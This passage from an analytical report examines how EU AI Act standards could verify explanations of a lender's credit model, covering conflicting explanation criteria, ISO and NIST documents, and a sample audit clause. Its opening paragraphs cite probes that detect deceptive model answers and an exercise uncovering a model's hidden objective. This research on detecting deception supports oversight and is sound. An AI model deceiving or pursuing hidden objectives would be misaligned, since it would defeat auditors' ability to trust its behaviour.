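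This argument applies to claims that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for measuring bias, robustness to specified changes or the presence of a capability. Those properties cover most of what an authority would want to know about a credit model, and an auditor can check them without looking inside the model.

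Article 14 is their example of a requirement too loose to verify. It requires overseers to interpret outputs correctly but gives no accuracy threshold and no method for checking accuracy. A provider could technically comply by supplying heat maps that highlight the parts of the input with the highest attribution scores. The loan officer would have an interpretation tool but little reason to believe its interpretations were correct.

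National authorities have more power than voluntary evaluators. Under Article 21, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a provider that receives a reasoned request must hand over the information and documentation needed to show that its system complies, along with any logs it controls. But an authority could not repeat any of Mahale's searches from a circuit diagram in the documentation, because it would need to run the network and change its activations.

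Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary agreements: linear probes, activation swaps, and comparisons of a model before and after training. They cite work in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. All of this work required access that outside evaluators normally lack.

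They don't think interpretability is mature enough to close the gap alone, and the disagreements between analysts are another reason for caution. The results of swapping activations depend on the same choices that Mahale varied, so two evaluators with full access to the lender's network could still file different findings. But each could rerun the other's analysis with the same settings and find out which choice caused the difference, which neither can do from documents alone.

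## How a standard can handle criteria that conflict

A standard could end some disagreements between evaluators by requiring them all to use the same settings. It would still have to establish which settings are right, and which criteria matter when an explanation can't meet all of them. The most ambitious approach, a single set of axioms that every auditor applies to every explanation, would probably be too weak to be useful, impossible to satisfy, or dependent on choices that auditors make differently.

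### Whether one set of axioms could serve every auditor

An auditor might ask any of four questions about the lender's credit model, and each needs different criteria.

| Question | What a good answer needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| What should the applicant change? | The change is feasible and gets this applicant approved | Complete and linear attributions can be no better than guessing (Bilodeau and colleagues). On some models, no attribution method is both robust and a reliable guide to recourse (Fokkema and colleagues) |
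| Would a second auditor file the same account? | The account doesn't depend on the analyst or, if the certificate has to last, on retraining | No ranking is stable, faithful and free of ties under the Rashomon property (Caraker and colleagues). Different reasonable analyses of one network often lead to different statements (Mahale) |
| Does the model use a forbidden feature? | The answer is yes exactly when changing that feature alone can change the output | An irrelevant feature can have the highest SHAP score (Huang and Marques-Silva), and direct queries can miss a rare use |
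| By what internal steps does it decide? | The steps match the network's at every stage and under interventions | Almost any algorithm matches if the alignment map can be anything (Sutter and colleagues), and several circuits can pass the same test (Méloux and colleagues) |

Criteria from different rows can also contradict each other. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom that networks with the same outputs must get the same attributions suits the first and third questions, which are only about outputs, but not the fourth. Suppose one network checks whether an applicant has both proof of identity and an income, then whether they have both proof of identity and collateral, and approves them if either is true. Another checks for an income or collateral, then for proof of identity, and approves applicants who pass both checks. The two networks make the same decision about every applicant but take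 different steps, so a description of those steps must be different for each network.

A standards body could avoid this contradiction by starting each axiom with "if the question is about outputs" or "if the question is about internal steps". The axioms would formally be one set, but in practice they would be several lists in one document.

Without such conditions, the set could contain only requirements that all four questions share. It might require an explanation to identify the version of the model it describes, and any predictions it makes about that model's outputs to be correct for 99% of a random sample. An exact copy of the model meets both requirements, so they are consistent. But a letter that only repeats the lender's decision also meets them, as does either half of the network with two identical pathways.

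A stronger set of criteria rules out more explanations. If the set also requires a stable, full ranking, no explanation can satisfy it when the Rashomon property holds. If it requires attributions to provide both recourse and robustness, then for some models no method can satisfy it. Palumbo and colleagues' four axioms can all hold together, but whether an explanation meets them depends on settings that each analyst chooses.

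This argument combines several theorems, none of which directly proves that one set of criteria cannot serve every auditor. A proof would need a definition of "serve" that covers scores, letters and circuits. The closest results are narrower. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* shows which of its axioms can all be satisfied at once, but only for counterfactual explanations, and Smola and Smola's theorem about finite lists of criteria concerns fairness. The argument is also weaker for simple models, because a lender that adds up points from a published table can meet many of the stronger requirements at once.

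### What current standards require

Technical specification TS 6254, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes what developers, auditors, regulators, people affected by decisions and other stakeholders want from explanations, and which methods might help them (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification's stated scope is description and guidance, with no mention of pass marks, and it describes its list of methods as non-exhaustive.

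TS 6254 addresses one conflict, between comprehension and faithfulness, with the example of a loan applicant. The applicant needs an explanation based on things they can understand and control, so it "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. That is sensible advice for a refusal letter, but the passage sets no limit on how much faithfulness a lender may give up.

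The definitions also allow an explanation to express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the lender's network refuses an applicant because their debts are too high for their collateral. If their debts are also too high for their income under the lender's written policy, a letter that mentions only income could count as an explanation. An auditor who wants to know how the network decided would have to ask for a rationale.

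The specification also has an annex on limitations. In the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft, the annex's headings include over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload, but none refers to a conflict between criteria.

NIST IR 8312, a 2021 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out four principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within its limits. The report acknowledges that a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard to follow, and that simplifying it may leave it incomplete. It lets system designers decide how to balance the two.

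European harmonised standards have more legal weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies that follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

The first of these standards, EN 18286, failed its first vote as a draft and received 1,288 comments, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining an organisation's quality management system, so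 it concerns the lender's procedures more than the correctness of any particular explanation.

The standards on transparency and human oversight, which matter more for explanations, are still drafts, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The public enquiry on the oversight draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026).

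That draft has a clause on interpreting outputs and on interpretation tools. According to DIN's table of contents, the clause is about a page long, including a part on training material, which leaves little room to specify how a lender should check that an interpretation tool is right. The draft on transparency contains requirements as well as guidance, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. But a general requirement to be transparent would not resolve the conflicts between criteria either.

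Outsiders have limited ways to influence these choices. ETUC notes that ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, and DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the oversight draft. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Greater openness matters because choosing between conflicting criteria partly means deciding whose questions to answer.

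### Fixing the question and the settings

The simplest way to avoid many conflicts is to choose criteria by purpose, as TS 6254 does in a general way when it separates the aims of applicants, developers and auditors. No single explanation then has to both describe a model's circuit and tell a refused applicant how to get a loan. The four-fifths rule is a precedent from fairness regulation, as it sets one measure for one use. The drawback is that a lender needs several kinds of evidence, and good results on one question establish little about the others.

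Criteria can conflict even when explanations serve a single purpose, so a standard also needs to rank them. Fokkema and colleagues, for example, would put recourse ahead of robustness. Under that ranking, an auditor who finds that two similar applicants received very different advice would check whether both pieces of advice work, rather than count the difference as a failure.

A standards body could also fix the technical choices that make analysts disagree, such as the baseline for attributions, the method of replacing activations or the kind of alignment map. Sutter and colleagues, for example, advise using linear maps when features are probably stored linearly. Fixing these choices makes results easier to compare, but the list has to be long, because in Mahale's study fixing any one choice still left most pairs of analyses in disagreement.

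Fixed settings can also lead every auditor to make the same mistake. If a standard allowed only linear maps, every auditor would miss a variable that the network stored non-linearly, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Lan and colleagues warn against locking in assumptions this early in the field. It would probably be better to require a small range of settings and have analysts report how much the result varies across them. Combining three ways of replacing activations, three ways of corrupting inputs and two metrics would require 18 analyses, which is feasible for a small credit model but could take a lot of compute for a large language model.

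### Reporting errors and disagreement

An auditor can report conflicting measurements separately instead of combining them into a single verdict, as with Barez and colleagues' five dimensions or Palumbo and colleagues' separate error for each axiom. An authority can then reject any explanation that is worse than another on at least one measure and better on none.

But a profile doesn't determine whether the lender may use the model, so an authority would still have to set a limit for each measure. If the limits were loose enough for both readings of the 2-SAT network to pass, the lender could file whichever it preferred.

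Mahale's filing test deals with disagreement between analysts by requiring a minimum share of analyses to support the same statement. If α is the tolerated share of dissenting analyses and there are many analyses, the chance that two random ones disagree is at most

1 − (1 − α)²

To keep disagreement below 10%, the tolerance would therefore have to be about 5%, and the analyses of GPT-2 small already failed to meet a tolerance of 20%.

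An agreement threshold also favors vague statements. All analysts could agree that "the network uses the applicant's file to reach a decision", so it would pass at any tolerance, while a correct and specific statement would fail if only the best method could establish it. A threshold is useful only if the standard also specifies what the statement has to contain.

When several answers are equally good, the lender could report all of them, or a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest this for rankings, Fokkema and colleagues for recourse, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for mechanisms. Reporting this way makes the answer less decisive and sometimes produces a list too long for anyone to use.

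### Disclosing what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims about networks. They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They base this proposal on econometrics, where researchers evaluate causal claims through their stated assumptions, but they accept that the practice did not end disputes there.

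They call the relevant conditions identification assumptions, because these have to hold before an experiment can single out one causal account. A good test score doesn't replace them. It shows what happened when someone changed the network, but not that the proposed mechanism was responsible. The assumptions depend on the method:

| Method | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|
| Swapping activations | The chosen components account for every causal pathway, swaps don't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question |
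| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features | The features are the network's own and not an arbitrary redescription, they can't be split further, each stands for one concept, and none that matters is missing |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives interventions, and the search has found a real match, not a statistical artefact |
| Probes followed by removal of information | The information is concentrated in a few neurons or a small part of the activations, the removal is complete, and the change in behaviour reflects the concept |

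This kind of disclosure would have helped with the lender's network, where a swap activated an otherwise unused neuron. The analyst would have had to state that no dormant pathway was involved, which another auditor could have tested. Lin and Liu give a similar example from sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is evidence against the assumption that the method recovers the network's own features.

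The list for causal abstraction lacks the most important item, a limit on the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps matched a wrong algorithm to the network on new inputs and under interventions, so an analyst could plausibly affirm both assumptions in the table and still report a match that reveals little about the network. Lin and Liu do not present their lists as fixed, and a standard that uses them should add an item stating which class of maps is permitted.

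To find out how common the problem is, they audited ten well-known papers:

- None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them.
- None had what they counted as a falsifiability test, and three had a partial one.
- Five used a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, three did so partly, and two kept them apart.

One person coded all ten papers, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common these practices are. Some of the codes also seem harsh. The audit records no falsifiability evidence for Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2, although Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the circuit includes everything that matters by searching for sets of components that would make it fail, and reported finding some.

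A second audit used two coders and 30 papers, and again found no dedicated sections. But the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section, so this result adds little. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed assumptions, giving the same answer for 57% of papers (Cohen's kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that current papers don't state assumptions clearly. It could also mean that the coding rules were unclear.

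The low agreement suggests that if a standard only told lenders to disclose their assumptions, two auditors might disagree about whether a lender had done so. A form with a fixed heading for each assumption and its test would be easier to check. Even then, disclosure only makes a conflict visible. Two lenders could list opposite assumptions and both comply, leaving the authority to work out which was right. A lender could also copy the same paragraph into every filing.

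### Testing whether explanations help with prediction

An auditor could test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, instead of asking whether it is the only correct one. *Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark for this. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. They trained a third of the models to explain the true rule, a third to explain a false rule based on different information, and a third to give no explanation.

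An AI model then saw ten of each trained model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second AI model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The instructions were the same for every tool, so the benchmark measured what the tool's output added.

When the trained models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When the explanations were false or absent, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads intermediate layers as if they were outputs gave no reliable benefit. An automated search of 78 further experiments found only modest improvements over the gradient methods.

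The researchers' explanation is that the gradient scores mostly reflected which pieces of information drove the decision, while scores from many of the other tools mostly reflected what each piece of information was and its value, whether or not the model used it.

The comparison with an auditor who has no tool is essential, and *Pando* includes a proof of why. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. With the best possible use of the evidence, the gain in accuracy from adding W is at most

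√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information, in natural units, that W provides about Y beyond everything else the auditor has. If the tool adds no information, it can't improve the best possible predictions. An auditor who predicts well with a tool should therefore check whether the same evidence without the tool would have been enough. The bound is less useful as a measure of how good a tool is, because even 0.005 units, or about 0.007 bits, would be compatible with a gain of 5 points.

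A predictive test avoids much of the identifiability problem because two different explanations can both pass if both help with prediction, but it can't distinguish between them. If a standard is meant to cover what happens when someone disables a component, the test has to include such interventions.

*Pando*'s results also may not carry over directly to credit models. The evaluation used only cases on which the trained model followed its hidden rule, so it did not test whether a tool helps find unexpected mistakes. The auditor saw randomly chosen decisions, whereas a real auditor can change one feature at a time and would often learn more from each query. A loan officer may also not be able to use evidence that helps an advanced language model. Even so, the result is a good reason not to reward access to a model's internals unless that access improves on simpler tests.

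### Guidelines that change with the evidence

Lan and colleagues argue for guidelines that researchers can revise at any time, with public evidence for each change. They want the guidelines to contain only minimal requirements, leave out personal preferences that lack strong reasons, and serve as "guides, not doctrines". They also propose tracking which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If later work refuted an assumption, an auditor could find the claims that relied on it.

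Their examples from other fields include MIAME, a list of the minimum information biologists should report about certain gene experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Such rules help readers judge a study without deciding its conclusion in advance. But Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, which would be especially harmful if a lender displayed the result as a certificate.

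Flexible guidelines also fit poorly with the legal role of a harmonised standard. EN 18286 took more than eight months to go from the end of its public enquiry in January to legal effect in October, and each new edition of a standard may need another review. A standards body could cite outside guidelines without a date, and under ISO's usual wording the latest edition would apply. But a lender's obligations could then change without the Commission checking the new text. It would be safer to put stable requirements in the standard, such as a requirement to test advice on the deployed model, and leave the details of circuit analysis to guidelines that auditors treat as non-binding.

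### Choosing a simpler model

The lender can avoid several conflicts by using a model that people can understand directly. If the model is a short table of points with a cut-off, for example, the table is an exact explanation and recourse no longer conflicts with robustness. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that firms should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She has suggested requiring firms that offer an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

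TS 6254 includes inherently interpretable models among its approaches, and notes that a structure with millions of parameters doesn't usually count as one. Interpretable models may be less accurate, which could mean more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Rudin's reporting requirement would at least show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose, and if the loss were close to zero, the lender would have little reason to use a network.

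A simple model doesn't remove every conflict. One table could give most of its points to income and an equally accurate one could give most to savings, so a ranking of features could still change after retraining. A table can also use postcode as a proxy for race, although an auditor would at least see the postcode in it.

### Passing by choosing the test

A standard that leaves the method open creates an incentive to try different methods until one gives a favourable result. Suppose an unsound explanation has a 10% chance of passing any one of ten acceptable analyses, and the results are independent. A lender that tries all ten has about a 65% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Real analyses of one model are rarely independent, so the chance would usually be lower. But an auditor who sees only the successful analysis can't tell how many others failed.

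This matters under the AI Act because lenders assess their own credit models, so a lender could choose both the explanation and the test. Han and colleagues' rankings of attribution methods and Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on untrained models show how much that choice might help the lender, even if no one falsifies data.

Fixing the method gives analysts less freedom to choose a favorable one, but then lenders can design their models and explanations to do well on that one test. No standard can completely solve both problems. A standard could fix the question and the required evidence, let analysts propose a method, and make them register their settings before they see the results. The auditor, not the lender, should choose the test files. Analysts could still register a poor method, but they could no longer run many and report the best.

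### A sample clause for the credit model

The following illustrative clause combines several of these options. It does not require a single attribution score or a full ranking, so it avoids the contradictions that come with them. In the example where either an income or collateral of 40,000 euros is enough for approval, one applicant's letter would read "4,900 more income or 5,100 more collateral" and a nearly identical applicant's would read "5,100 more income or 4,900 more collateral". Both applicants get workable options, and the small difference between their files changes the advice only slightly.

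The clause burdens the lender, which would have to honour its advice even after replacing the model. It would also probably miss a secret rule that approves anyone who asks for exactly 7,777 euros. The clause's numbers are policy choices that a standards body would need to justify and test.

1. The lender shall identify the version of the model that each explanation describes, and repeat the tests in this clause when it deploys a new version.
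2. For each refusal, the lender shall list the smallest change to each feature within the applicant's control that would lead to approval. If no such change to a single feature works, it shall look for a combination that does and report the result. It shall run every changed file through the deployed model before sending the letter, and honour the advice for six months if the rest of the file stays the same.
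3. For each forbidden feature, the auditor shall draw 3,000 files at random, try ten other values of the feature in each, and compare the loan limits. Any difference shows that the model uses the feature. If there is none, the auditor shall report 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of files would show a difference in this test. Because the test does not detect proxies, the lender shall also report approval rates by group.
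4. The lender may choose whether to describe the model's internal steps. If it does, two analysts shall work independently and register their methods, assumptions and permitted alignment maps in advance. They shall report every analysis they run, with a separate error for each axiom they test.
5. The auditor shall choose the files for those tests, including files from a group of applicants whom the analysts did not use to fit their maps. The analysts shall repeat the tests on a randomly initialised copy of the network and report both sets of results.
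6. The lender shall file both analysts' accounts and rely only on the claims they share. Where the accounts conflict, it shall write "not established", and the analysts shall rerun each other's work to look for the cause.
7. The auditor shall report the result for each question separately, without an overall mark. The standards body shall review the tests every two years.
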